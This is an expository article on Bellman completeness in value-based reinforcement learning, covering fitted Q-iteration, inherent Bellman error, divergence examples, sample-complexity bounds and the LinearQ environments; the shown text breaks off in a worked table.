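# Bellman completeness and the network size it demands in value-based reinforcement learning

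## How Q-learning trains a network on its own predictions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from rewards, without examples of correct behaviour. Value-based methods train a function that predicts how much reward will follow each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. Q-learning is the standard value-based method.

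Q-learning doesn't have access to the true future reward, so it computes training targets from its current prediction function, fits a new function to them, and repeats. The network must therefore be able to represent the intermediate targets as well as the final prediction function, and the targets can require a far larger network than the final function does.

### States, actions and Q*

The usual model of the problem is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $r(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

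Two conventions keep the total reward finite. Under a finite horizon, the process stops after $H$ steps and the rewards are added without discounting. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses this convention. Under discounting, the process may run forever, but a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. If no single reward exceeds $R$, the discounted total cannot exceed $R/(1-\gamma)$. The formulas below include $\gamma$. Setting it to 1 and making a separate prediction for each time step gives the finite-horizon version.

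A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value function gives the expected total reward from a state when the agent follows the policy. Its Q-function gives the expected total when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy. The optimal Q-function, $Q^*(s,a)$, gives the highest expected total that any policy can achieve after taking $a$ in $s$. For any function $f(s,a)$, the greedy policy picks the action with the largest value of $f$ in each state. The greedy policy of $Q^*$ is optimal, so an agent that has $Q^*$ can act optimally without planning, by comparing one number per action.

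A game has two rooms, A with a prize of 1 and B with a prize of 4. In either room the agent can take the prize, which ends the game, or move to the other room for no reward. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.5$. Taking the prize is worth 1 in A and 4 in B. Moving from A to B is worth 2, half the value of the best action in B. Moving from B to A is worth 1, half the value of the best action in A. These four values are Q*, and the greedy policy moves from A to B and takes the prize in B.

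### The Bellman update

The calculation just made for room A, reward now plus the discounted best value at the next state, works for any guess $f$ about the future. It is the Bellman update $B$:

$$(Bf)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} f(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{s'}$ is the average over possible next states. The update uses the exact immediate reward and relies on $f$ only to estimate the value of what follows. The update is useful because a function equals Q* if and only if the update leaves it unchanged, a theorem Jamieson states in *Lecture 2* of a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning.

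That suggests an algorithm. Store one number for each state and action in a table, start with zeros, and apply $B$ until the numbers stop moving. In the two-room game this takes three updates:

| | A, take | A, move | B, take | B, move | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| $f_1 = Bf_0$ | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| $f_2 = Bf_1$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $f_3 = Bf_2$ (equal to Q*) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

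The first row after the zeros is the reward function, so its greedy policy considers only immediate rewards and takes the reward of 1 in room A. After one more update, the values also include the reward of 4 in the next room.

Convergence does not depend on the game being small. Suppose two functions $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every state and action. Then their maxima over actions at any next state also differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and averaging over next states cannot widen the gap. The reward is the same in both updates and cancels, and the factor $\gamma$ shrinks what is left to at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. Now let $g$ be Q*, which the update leaves alone. Each update multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, which gives the bound that Fan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning*, take as their starting point:

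$$\|f_k - Q^*\|_\infty \le \gamma^k\, \|f_0 - Q^*\|_\infty$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value over all states and actions. In the example, the error bounds are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and the actual errors are no larger.

*Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel, 2005) gives a matching guarantee for behaviour. After $N$ exact updates from zero, the greedy policy falls short of the optimal return by at most $2\gamma^N R/(1-\gamma)^2$. With rewards up to 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, 73 updates bring the shortfall below 0.1. With a finite horizon of $H$ steps, the algorithm sets the prediction after the last step to zero, works backwards, and reaches Q* exactly after $H$ updates.

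### Replacing the table by a network

A table of Q-values would be too large for Atari games. The screen has 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours, so the number of possible images has about 70,800 digits. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) also call the table approach "totally impractical" because it estimates every entry separately, so experience in one state doesn't improve the estimate for a similar one. Jamieson points out in *Lecture 12* that the amount of data a table needs grows in proportion to the number of states.

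The remedy is to replace the table with a parameterized function, such as a neural network, and the exact update with regression on data. Ernst and colleagues named this scheme fitted Q-iteration. Its input is a set of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state $s$, the action $a$ taken there, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.

1. Start with $f_0 = 0$ everywhere.
2. For every recorded transition, compute a target from the current function: $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} f_k(s',a')$.
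3. Choose as $f_{k+1}$ the function, among those the network can produce, that minimises the average of $(f(s,a) - y)^2$ over the data.
4. Return to step 2 with $f_{k+1}$. After the last round, output the greedy policy.

In the first round, the targets are just the observed rewards, so $f_1$ approximates the reward function. Later rounds keep the same inputs and update only the targets.

A single target is noisy when the next state is random, but the average target for a given $s$ and $a$ is exactly $(Bf_k)(s,a)$, and least-squares regression estimates averages. With plenty of data, $f_{k+1}$ is therefore the closest function to $Bf_k$ that the network can produce, with errors weighted by how often each state-action pair occurs in the data. If the network can produce $Bf_k$, the round performs an exact Bellman update on the state-action pairs the data covers. Otherwise, an error remains that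 more data cannot remove, and the next round computes its targets from the flawed result.

Mnih and colleagues' deep Q-learning is an incremental version of the same procedure. The agent stores its transitions in a large memory. The algorithm repeatedly draws a small random batch from it and takes one gradient step to move the network's predictions towards the targets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes a later version that takes the values in the targets from a second copy of the network, called the target network. The target network's weights stay frozen for a fixed number of steps, and then the algorithm replaces them with the main network's current weights.

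Freezing the target network ties the method to fitted Q-iteration. Between two copies, the targets come from one unchanging function $f_k$, and the gradient steps work on the regression problem of step 3. Fan and colleagues show that if training solves that problem fully, and the network can represent the target, one period between copies amounts to one exact update. They also explain that if the same weights appear in both the prediction and the target, and training minimises the loss through both, the minimum can lie far from a solution of $f = Bf$, because the loss then contains the variance of the targets, which also changes with the weights. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, likewise treat deep Q-learning with a slowly changing target network as a stochastic approximation of fitted Q-iteration. The match is loose in practice,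 since training stops each regression early and gathers new data as the policy changes. But fitted Q-iteration is the version that theorists can analyse, and a target that the network cannot represent is an obstacle for both methods.

### A regression target that moves

Each round of fitted Q-iteration is ordinary supervised learning, in which the network is fit to target values by minimizing squared error. But the targets change between rounds because they depend on the network's own weights, whereas in supervised learning, as Mnih and colleagues note, they are fixed before training begins. The first target is the reward function, the second is roughly the best two-step return, the third is roughly the best three-step return, and so on. Each later target is computed from an imperfect fit to the one before.

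The changing targets can make training unstable. Chen and Jiang point out that fitted Q-iteration may oscillate forever, because a restricted set of functions may not contain one that a round of fitting leaves unchanged. Ernst and colleagues guarantee convergence for regression methods that predict a weighted average of the target values, provided the weights stay the same from round to round. These methods include nearest-neighbour prediction but not neural networks.

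Training a network on its own predictions also changes what it must be able to represent. Ernst and colleagues observed that the regression method must be able to model every function in the sequence, and that these functions are "a priori totally unpredictable in shape". They therefore argued for flexible methods such as decision trees. Fixing a network architecture in advance means assuming that it can fit these functions without knowing their shapes.

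### What a network of a given size can represent

The function class $F$ of an architecture is the set of all functions it can produce as its weights vary. A larger network of the same kind has a larger function class. Realizability means that $F$ contains Q*.

In supervised learning, the function class only needs to contain the function to be learned. The corresponding condition in fitted Q-iteration is realizability, which requires $F$ to contain $Q^*$. Since $BQ^* = Q^*$, realizability guarantees that the network can represent the target when the current function is already $Q^*$. It does not guarantee that the network can represent the target $Bf$ for other functions $f$ that arise during training. Bellman completeness is the stronger condition that $Bf$ lies in $F$ for every $f$ in $F$.

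Whether a given function belongs to $F$ is a question about network size, and for the simplest networks it has an exact answer. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(x, 0)$. A two-layer network has one hidden layer of such neurons, followed by an output that adds them up with weights. (The count of two includes the output layer.) Its width $m$ is the number of neurons in the hidden layer. When the state and the action are each a single number, as in the environment that Zhou and colleagues study, the network computes

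$$f(s,a) = c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha_i s + \beta_i a + c_i)$$

where all the coefficients are free to vary in training.

For a fixed action, the term $\beta_i a$ is constant, so each neuron's contribution to $f$, plotted against $s$, is flat at zero on one side of a single point and a sloping straight line on the other. This graph has one bend, or none if $\alpha_i = 0$. A sum of such graphs can bend only where one of them does. For each action, the graph of a two-layer network of width $m$ therefore has at most $m$ bends and at most $m+1$ straight pieces.

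*Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (Arora, Basu and colleagues, 2016) proves that a two-layer network needs at least $p-1$ neurons to represent a function of one variable with $p$ straight pieces, and that $p$ neurons are always enough. For example, a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 at $s=0$ to 1 at $s=1$, returns to 0 at $s=2$ and is flat elsewhere has four pieces and three bends. Three neurons produce it: $\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)$. The tent's height doesn't affect the count, so representing a tiny zigzag exactly takes as many neurons as representing a tall one with the same number of bends, while a steep straight line needs very few.

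The limit of one bend per neuron applies only to networks with a single hidden layer. In deeper networks, the number of bends can grow exponentially with the number of layers, but *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) cautions that these networks can represent only a small subset of the functions with that many bends.

When the states are whole numbers, the network has to match the required values only at $s = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, so we count non-zero second differences instead of bends. The second difference, $f(s+2) - 2f(s+1) + f(s)$, is zero exactly when three neighbouring values lie on a line. A neuron's output has one non-zero second difference if it bends at a whole number and two if it bends between whole numbers. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1.5)$ takes the values 0, 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 at $s = 0$ to $4$, with second differences 0.5, 0.5 and 0. So $m$ neurons produce at most $2m$ non-zero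 second differences, which is the form of the count that Zhou and colleagues use. A function that alternates between 0 and 1 on the whole numbers from 0 to 100 has 99 non-zero second differences, so a two-layer network needs at least 50 neurons to reproduce it.

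## What Bellman completeness requires and what it guarantees

Bellman completeness is a condition on all the functions in the class, whereas counting second differences only determines whether a two-layer network can produce one given function.

### Definition and origin

Let $BF$ denote the set of all functions $Bf$ with $f$ in $F$. The class $F$ is Bellman complete if

$$BF \subseteq F$$

In a finite-horizon problem, each time step $h$ has its own class $F_h$, and completeness requires that $Bf$ lie in $F_h$ for every $f$ in $F_{h+1}$. Because the update $B$ depends on the environment's reward function and transition probabilities, the same network architecture can be complete for one game and incomplete for another.

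The inherent Bellman error measures how far a class is from being complete:

$$\mathcal{I}(F) = \sup_{f \in F}\ \inf_{g \in F}\ \|g - Bf\|_\mu$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of state-action pairs in the data, and $\|\cdot\|_\mu$ is the root-mean-square size of a function under that distribution. The inner part is the distance from $Bf$ to the closest member of $F$, which is the error one round of fitted Q-iteration would leave even with unlimited data. The outer part is the largest such error over all the functions $f$ the network can produce. This error is zero for a complete class.

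The idea comes from work on fitted value iteration, a relative of fitted Q-iteration that learns one value per state and uses a simulator to compare actions. Chen and Jiang credit the 2005 conference paper *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration* (Szepesvári and Munos) with the assumption that a function class is approximately closed under the Bellman update. Munos and Szepesvári later defined the inherent Bellman error in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (2008) and based their guarantees on it.

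The inherent Bellman error was introduced because the usual measure from regression gave the wrong answer. The regression measure is how closely $F$ can approximate each function in an outside family of plausible targets, such as all functions with limited slope. But small published examples already showed that fitted value iteration can diverge even when $F$ contains the optimal value function exactly. The inherent Bellman error instead measures how closely $F$ can approximate the Bellman updates of its own functions, and it is infinite in those examples.

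### The zero-function test

A network whose output weights and output constant are all zero computes the zero function, so the function class of any such architecture contains it. Completeness then puts $B0$, which is the reward function $r$, in the class as well. Applying the condition to $r$ puts $Br$ in the class, and so on:

$$0,\qquad B0 = r,\qquad B^20 = Br,\qquad B^30,\ \dots\ \to\ Q^*$$

A complete network must represent every function in this sequence, so an architecture that cannot represent the reward function is not Bellman complete, however simple $Q^*$ may be. Zhou and colleagues built environments in which the difference in complexity between the reward function and $Q^*$ is as large as the state space.

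The same sequence shows how completeness relates to realizability. Chen and Jiang point out that a finite complete class always contains $Q^*$. If it did not, repeated updates from any starting function in the class would never reach $Q^*$, but each would shrink the remaining distance by at least the factor $\gamma$. The distances would all differ, so the updates would produce infinitely many different functions, which a finite class cannot contain. An infinite complete class contains functions arbitrarily close to $Q^*$.

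A version of the test also applies to classes that are only nearly complete. If $F$ contains the zero function, the distance from $r$ to the nearest member of $F$ is one of the distances in the definition of $\mathcal{I}(F)$, so it cannot exceed $\mathcal{I}(F)$. For example, if the closest function an architecture can represent is 0.3 away from $r$, its inherent Bellman error is at least 0.3. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use this fact for linear classes, whose members are weighted sums of fixed features. They also subtract the reward from the update and conclude that the class must nearly represent the expected best next value, $\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\max_{a'} f(s',a')]$, by itself.

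Passing the test for the whole sequence is still not enough, because a network can compute many functions that lie nowhere on the path from zero to $Q^*$. If it can represent $r$, it can represent $-r$ by flipping the signs of its output weights and constant. Updating $-r$ gives

$$B(-r)(s,a) = r(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{a'} r(s',a')\Big]$$

which involves the worst reward at the next state. An agent that maximises reward has no use for this function, but a complete class must contain it.

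### Why a larger class can lose completeness

Realizability requires only that the set contain $Q^*$, whereas completeness requires that it contain the Bellman update of every function in it, so adding a function can break completeness but not realizability. The small examples below use the two-room game, where successive updates from zero gave $f_1$ (the reward), $f_2$ and then $Q^*$. Their errors weight the game's four state-action pairs equally.

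| Class | Contains $Q^*$ | Complete | Inherent Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{Q^*\}$ | yes | yes | 0 |
| $\{0, Q^*\}$ | yes | no | 1.12 |
| $\{0, f_1, f_2, Q^*\}$ | yes | yes | 0 |
| $\{0, f_1, f_2, Q^*\}$ and the constant 1 | yes | no | 0.35 |

The class containing only $Q^*$ is complete because $BQ^* = Q^*$. Adding the zero function makes it incomplete, since $B0$ is the reward function, which is not in the class. Also adding $f_1$ and $f_2$ makes the class complete again. Then adding the constant function 1 makes it incomplete, because its update assigns 0.5 to moving in either room and no function in the class does that. The class of all functions on the four pairs, which is what a table provides, is automatically complete.

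Adding functions to a class can break Bellman completeness, though it can never remove $Q^*$. Chen and Jiang describe this as the main drawback of the condition. Zanette (2023), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, contrasts this with ordinary statistics, where someone whose model fits poorly can enlarge it and accept the need for more data. Under Bellman completeness, the enlarged class must also represent the Bellman update of each new function, so the violation may get worse.

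If a two-layer neural network of width $m$ can represent $Q^*$, so can every wider one. But a network that satisfies Bellman completeness may lose it when widened, unless it is already wide enough to represent every function on the state-action pairs. The class $\{Q^*\}$ is also complete, but a network with free weights can't be limited to it because it always represents many other functions, including zero.

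Chen and Jiang state completeness for a pair of classes, where $F$ holds the candidate Q-functions and $G$ must contain $Bf$ for every $f$ in $F$. Enlarging $G$ alone never breaks this condition. Fitted Q-iteration uses one class for both purposes, so $G = F$. Chen and Jiang analyse a variant that keeps the classes separate and uses $G$ to estimate how far each candidate is from its own update. The network for $F$ can then be small, but the network for $G$ must still be large enough to represent the updates.

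Suppose the states are sorted into groups and $F$ contains every function that treats all states in a group alike. Chen and Jiang prove that $F$ is complete exactly when the grouping is a bisimulation, meaning that for each action, any two states in a group have the same reward and the same probability of moving to each group. Realizability is a weaker condition here, since it only requires states in a group to have the same $Q^*$ value for each action.

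In an environment with three states and one action, a function class can meet one of those two requirements but not the other. State X gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. State Y gives no reward and leads to Z, which gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.5$, X and Y are both worth 1, so a class whose functions must assign them the same value can represent $Q^*$. But their immediate rewards are 1 and 0, which the class can't represent, so it fails the zero-function test.

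Fitted Q-iteration still succeeds here. With equal amounts of data from each state, the first round predicts 0.5, the average reward, for the group X and Y, and 2 for Z. In the second round the targets for X and Y are both 1, and the prediction is exactly $Q^*$. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, prove more generally that when states are grouped and the optimal value is constant within each group, their version of value iteration converges to it. The algorithm can therefore succeed without completeness, but success is no longer guaranteed in general, and for other classes the results can be much worse.

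### Two states where fitted Q-iteration diverges

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's best-known example has two states, one action and no rewards, so $Q^*$ is zero in both states. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. The function class has a single weight $\theta$ and predicts $\theta$ in state 1 and $2\theta$ in state 2. Setting $\theta = 0$ gives $Q^*$ exactly.

Both states lead to state 2, where the current prediction is $2\theta$. The target is therefore $2\gamma\theta$ in both states. With equal amounts of data from each, regression chooses the new weight $\theta'$ that minimises

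$$(\theta' - 2\gamma\theta)^2 + (2\theta' - 2\gamma\theta)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $5\theta' = 6\gamma\theta$, so

$$\theta' = \frac{6\gamma}{5}\,\theta$$

If $\gamma$ is above $5/6$, the weight grows every round. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it is multiplied by 1.08 each round, so a starting weight of 1 becomes about 2.2 after ten rounds and about 2,200 after a hundred. The predictions would stay correct if $\theta$ started at exactly zero, but networks start from random weights, and a small error in the recorded rewards is enough to move $\theta$ off zero.

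One round at $\gamma = 0.9$ shows where the growth comes from. The predictions start at $(1, 2)$. The exact Bellman update gives $(1.8, 1.8)$, so the largest error falls from 2 to 1.8, consistent with the contraction argument. The class cannot represent two equal non-zero predictions, so least-squares fitting picks the closest pair of the form $(\theta', 2\theta')$, which is $(1.08, 2.16)$. This raises the largest error to 2.16, above its starting value. Least-squares fitting never increases the predictions' sum of squares but can raise their largest absolute value, while the Bellman update never increases the largest absolute value but can raise the sum of squares. Alternating the two steps can therefore increase both.

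The class passes the zero-function test in full because the reward, all later updates of it, and $Q^*$ are zero. The optimal policy is trivial because there is only one action. Completeness requires that a network can represent the reward function, but a network that can represent the reward function, the optimal Q-function and the optimal policy may still not be complete.

The problem shows up in the inherent Bellman error, which is infinite here. For a given $\theta$, the target is about $0.63\,\gamma|\theta|$ from the class in root-mean-square terms, and $\theta$ can be any number. Restricting $\theta$ to lie between $-1$ and $1$ makes the error finite and prevents divergence, but the predictions can still be wrong. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a positive weight rises to 1 and stays there, so the final predictions are $(1, 2)$, while the true values are $(0, 0)$.

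Whether the weight grows also depends on the mix of data. If state 1 supplies only a tenth of the data, the same calculation gives growth only for $\gamma$ above about 0.97, and if all the data comes from state 2, the weight shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ each round. With a single action, the errors don't harm behaviour, but Tsitsiklis and Van Roy note that with several actions the same procedure can produce poor policies even when the class contains the optimal values.

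This is a failure of one algorithm, and a better one might succeed with the same data. Chen and Jiang therefore looked for a problem on which every value-based algorithm would fail given only realizability and good data. They did not find one, but conjectured that one exists. Zanette writes that Foster and colleagues established exponential lower bounds without completeness in 2021, although extra conditions can make learning from realizability alone possible.

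### How much data fitted Q-iteration needs

When completeness does hold, the guarantee is strong. Chen and Jiang consider a finite class $F$ and $n$ independent transitions drawn from a fixed distribution. They prove that after many rounds, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the greedy policy's expected return is within $\varepsilon V_{\max}$ of the optimum, where $V_{\max} = R/(1-\gamma)$ is the largest possible return, provided that the number of transitions is of order

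$$n = O\left(\frac{C\,\ln(|F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,(1-\gamma)^4}\right)$$

The number of states does not appear directly. It can enter only through $C$ and $|F|$.

**Coverage**, $C$, is the largest ratio, over all policies, time steps and state-action pairs, of the probability that the agent is at a pair to the frequency of that pair in the data. If the data spreads evenly over 1,000 pairs and some policy reaches one of them with certainty, $C$ is 1,000. If some policy can reach a pair that is not in the data, $C$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

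The environment can make $C$ large no matter what data one collects. Chen and Jiang describe a tree in which every action leads to a new branch and one leaf gives a reward slightly more often than the others. With four actions and twenty levels, the tree has about a trillion leaves. Finding that leaf takes a number of samples proportional to the number of leaves, even if the learner chooses where to collect data and has classes that satisfy both realizability and the two-class form of completeness. But in a game whose images come from a small number of hidden positions, a suitable data distribution keeps $C$ no larger than the number of positions times the number of actions. For a maze with 100 cells and four actions, this limit is 400, however many different images of each cell the agent might see.

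**Class size, $\ln|F|$.** A network with $p$ weights stored in 32 bits each can produce at most $2^{32p}$ functions, so $\ln|F|$ is at most about $22p$. The data requirement in the bound therefore grows in proportion to the number of weights. If completeness requires a wider network to represent the updates, the bound also requires more transitions, even when memory and computing time are unlimited.

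Halving the permitted shortfall $\varepsilon$ takes four times as much data. In earlier analyses, including Munos and Szepesvári's, the error falls as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of samples, so halving it takes sixteen times as much. The failure probability $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm, so reducing it takes little extra data.

**Horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$.** Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes rewards matter about ten times further ahead and multiplies the bound by 10,000.

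### Why the errors stay under control

The proof bounds the error in one round, then over all rounds, and then in the policy. Let $e$ be the root-mean-square distance between the fitted function $f_k$ and its target $Bf_{k-1}$ on the data distribution. If the class $F$ is complete, it contains the target, so the round is an ordinary regression problem with a correct model, and $e^2$ is of order $V_{\max}^2\ln(|F|/\delta)/n$.

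The distance to $Q^*$ has two parts, the new fitting error and whatever error the target inherited from the previous round:

$$f_k - Q^* = (f_k - Bf_{k-1}) + (Bf_{k-1} - BQ^*)$$

The update shrinks the inherited part by $\gamma$. The fitting error is small on average over the data, but the agent may visit other pairs more often, and moving from the data distribution to any distribution $\nu$ that a policy can reach multiplies the root-mean-square error by at most $\sqrt{C}$. This gives

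$$\|f_k - Q^*\|_\nu \le \sqrt{C}\,e + \gamma\,\|f_{k-1} - Q^*\|_{\nu'}$$

where $\nu'$ describes the pairs one step later. Applying the inequality repeatedly produces the sum $\sqrt{C}\,e\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots)$, which is at most $\sqrt{C}\,e/(1-\gamma)$. The error of the starting function fades as $\gamma^k$.

A greedy agent picks a worse action only when the errors in its predictions outweigh the real difference between the actions. In each step it loses at most the sum of two prediction errors, one for the action it takes and one for the action it should have taken. Over the whole future this adds another factor of $2/(1-\gamma)$, so the shortfall is at most about

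$$\frac{2\sqrt{C}\,e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Setting this equal to $\varepsilon V_{\max}$ and solving for $n$ gives the bound above, where the fourth power comes from squaring the two horizon factors.

Completeness affects the result only through the size of $e$. In any one run, $F$ would only need to contain the updates of the functions that appear in that run. But those functions depend on the random data, and fitted Q-iteration uses the same data in every round. The proof therefore bounds the regression error for every $f$ in $F$ at once, and completeness is defined over the whole class for the same reason.

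If the class is not complete, a further term of $2\sqrt{C}\,\mathcal{I}(F)/(1-\gamma)^2$ remains however large $n$ becomes. Jamieson calls the inherent Bellman error, $\mathcal{I}(F)$, an "irreducible approximation floor". With rewards between 0 and 1, $C = 4$ and an inherent Bellman error of 0.01, the term is 4 at $\gamma = 0.9$, where the maximum return is 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the term is 400 and the maximum return is 100, so the bound no longer excludes any policy. These are worst-case limits, and a particular run may do far better, but a network that is only nearly complete can lose the guarantee altogether when the horizon is long.

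### When the data covers only some policies

The bound assumes that the data covers everything any policy might do. This is rarely true in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. For example, recordings of competent drivers contain few serious driving errors. It is more realistic to assume that the data covers one good policy and to aim to do at least as well as that policy.

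For linear classes, near-completeness still helps under this weaker assumption, but the price of a violation is higher. Golowich and Moitra give an efficient algorithm whose expected shortfall against the covered policy is at most

$$C_\pi \cdot \mathrm{poly}(d,H)\cdot\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon_{BE}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon_{BE}$ is the inherent Bellman error, $d$ is the number of features, $H$ is the horizon and $C_\pi$ measures how well the data covers that policy. Even with $\varepsilon_{BE} = 0$, nobody had previously proved such a guarantee for this setting.

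Because of the square root, a small inherent Bellman error can contribute a much larger shortfall. An error of 0.0001 can contribute a shortfall of order 0.01, a hundred times larger. Golowich and Moitra's $\varepsilon_{BE}$ is the largest absolute error, so the shortfall grows with the square root of the error itself. Chen and Jiang also write a square root, but their symbol stands for a squared error, so their floor is proportional to the error.

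A better offline algorithm cannot remove the square root. The paper constructs problems with two steps, two features and four actions in which every offline algorithm has a shortfall of at least order $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{BE}} + 1/\sqrt{n}$, even though the data covers the comparison policy well. For an agent that can gather its own data, this error adds only a term proportional to $\varepsilon_{BE}$. The comparison policy in these problems is not the optimal one, and the paper leaves open whether the square root remains when it is.

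Outside linear classes, exact completeness may not be enough for offline reinforcement learning. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove this in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, using a Bellman complete class of four functions that contains $Q^*$ and data that covers the optimal policy to within a factor of two.

The agent starts by choosing between actions $u$ and $v$. One pays 1 with probability $1/2$, the other with the slightly higher probability $1/2 + \Delta$. The better action leads to a random state in a large group $W_B$, and the worse one to a random state in a large group $W_A$. A forced move then takes the agent from $W_B$ to a state $s_B$, or from $W_A$ to a state $s_A$, where it chooses one last action from $x$, $y$ and $z$. At $s_B$, the right choice is $z$, which pays 1. At $s_A$, either $x$ or $y$ pays 1, but the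 policy that collected the data always chose $z$, so it is impossible to tell from the data which one.

Both groups have value 1 under optimal play, and according to $Q^*$ a wrong first action lowers the return by only $\Delta$. The learner loses more, because at $s_A$ it has to guess between $x$ and $y$. The safe plan is to reach $s_B$ and take $z$, but this requires knowing whether $u$ or $v$ leads to $s_B$.

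The learner can find out by comparing the rewards of $u$ and $v$, but telling probabilities of $1/2$ and $1/2+\Delta$ apart takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ samples. Alternatively, it can trace where each action leads. The data consists of separate transitions, so it would need to find the same group state twice, once as the result of $u$ or $v$ and once on the way to $s_A$ or $s_B$. In a large group such a match is unlikely until the number of samples approaches the square root of the number of states. The function class offers no help, since all four functions give every state in both groups the value 1. Reaching a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes at least on the order of

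$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\min\left\{\sqrt{|S|},\ \frac{1}{\Delta^2}\right\}$$

samples, where $|S|$ is the number of states. With many states and a small $\Delta$, this exceeds any fixed budget, although the class has four members. Recording whole episodes does not rescue the learner in general: a longer version of the problem gives a similar bound, with an additional limit that grows exponentially with the horizon.

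The result is consistent with Golowich and Moitra's because completeness for a linear class has to hold for every choice of weights, which constrains the environment far more than completeness for four functions does. Liu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the difference between estimating $Q^*$ and choosing a policy that is safe under the remaining uncertainty. Bellman completeness helps with estimation, but to choose the policy they need a further condition, such as a sizeable gap in every state between the values of the best and second-best actions. In their example that gap is $\Delta$, and when it is large, comparing rewards at the first step takes few samples.

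## An environment where two neurons represent Q* but completeness needs a layer as large as the state space

A Bellman complete network must represent the reward function, by the zero-function test. This is expensive if the reward function is much more complicated than $Q^*$. Zhou and colleagues constructed a family of environments, called LinearQ, in which the gap between the two grows without limit. Each environment has a size parameter $u$, and their Theorem 1 states four facts about the family:

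1. The number of states grows in proportion to $u$.
2. The accompanying dataset contains every action in every state.
3. A two-layer policy network with a fixed number of neurons, whatever $u$ is, can represent the optimal policy.
4. A two-layer Q-network that represents $Q^*$ and is also Bellman complete needs a number of neurons that grows at least in proportion to $u$.

The proof of the third fact uses 16 neurons, but it also shows that two are enough to represent $Q^*$. Almost all of the width in the fourth fact is therefore due to completeness.

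The theorem compares the network size needed to represent Q* with the size needed for completeness. It does not prove that Q-learning with a narrow network must fail on LinearQ, since completeness is sufficient for success but not necessary. Because the dataset has full coverage, any failure cannot be due to actions the agent never saw.

### The LinearQ environments

The states are the whole numbers from 0 to $3u+2$, and the agent starts in state 0. There are two actions, 0 and 1, and the environment is deterministic. The horizon is $3u+3$ steps, with no discounting. All rewards are multiples of $k/2$, where $k = 1/(3u+1)$.

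The environment is a corridor with exits. In every state before the last two, one action moves the agent forward by one state for a small reward. The other is an exit, which gives a one-time reward (possibly zero) and sends the agent to one of the last two states. Action 0 moves the agent forward in states 0 to $u$, and action 1 does so from state $u+1$ on. In state $3u+1$, the agent can collect one last reward of half a unit. State $3u+2$ is the end, where the agent stays and receives no further reward.

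In the table, rewards are in units of $k$.

| State $s$ | Action 0 leads to | Reward | Action 1 leads to | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to $u-1$ | $s+1$ | 2 | $3u+2$ if $s$ is even, $3u+1$ if odd | $3u+1.5-s$ if even, $3u+1-s$ if odd |
| $u$ | $u+1$ | 1.5 | as above | as above |
| $u+1$ to $2u$ | $3u+2$ if $s$ is even, $3u+1$ if odd | $4u+2-2s$ if even, $4u+1.5-2s$ if odd | $s+1$ | 1 |
| $2u+1$ to $3u$ | $3u+2$ | 0 | $s+1$ | 1 |
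| $3u+1$ | $3u+2$ | 0 | $3u+2$ | 0.5 |
| $3u+2$ | $3u+2$ | 0 | $3u+2$ | 0 |

The construction depends on the difference between even and odd states. An exit from an even state leads straight to the end. An exit from an odd state among the first $2u+1$ states leads to state $3u+1$, where the agent can still collect half a unit, and the lump sum is half a unit smaller to compensate. The immediate reward therefore depends on whether the state is even or odd, but $Q^*$ doesn't, because the total is the same as if every exit led straight to the end.

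With $u=4$ there are 15 states, and $k = 1/13$. All rewards and values below are again in units of $k$.

| State | Action 0: next | Reward | $Q^*$ | Action 1: next | Reward | $Q^*$ | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 18 | 14 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 0 |
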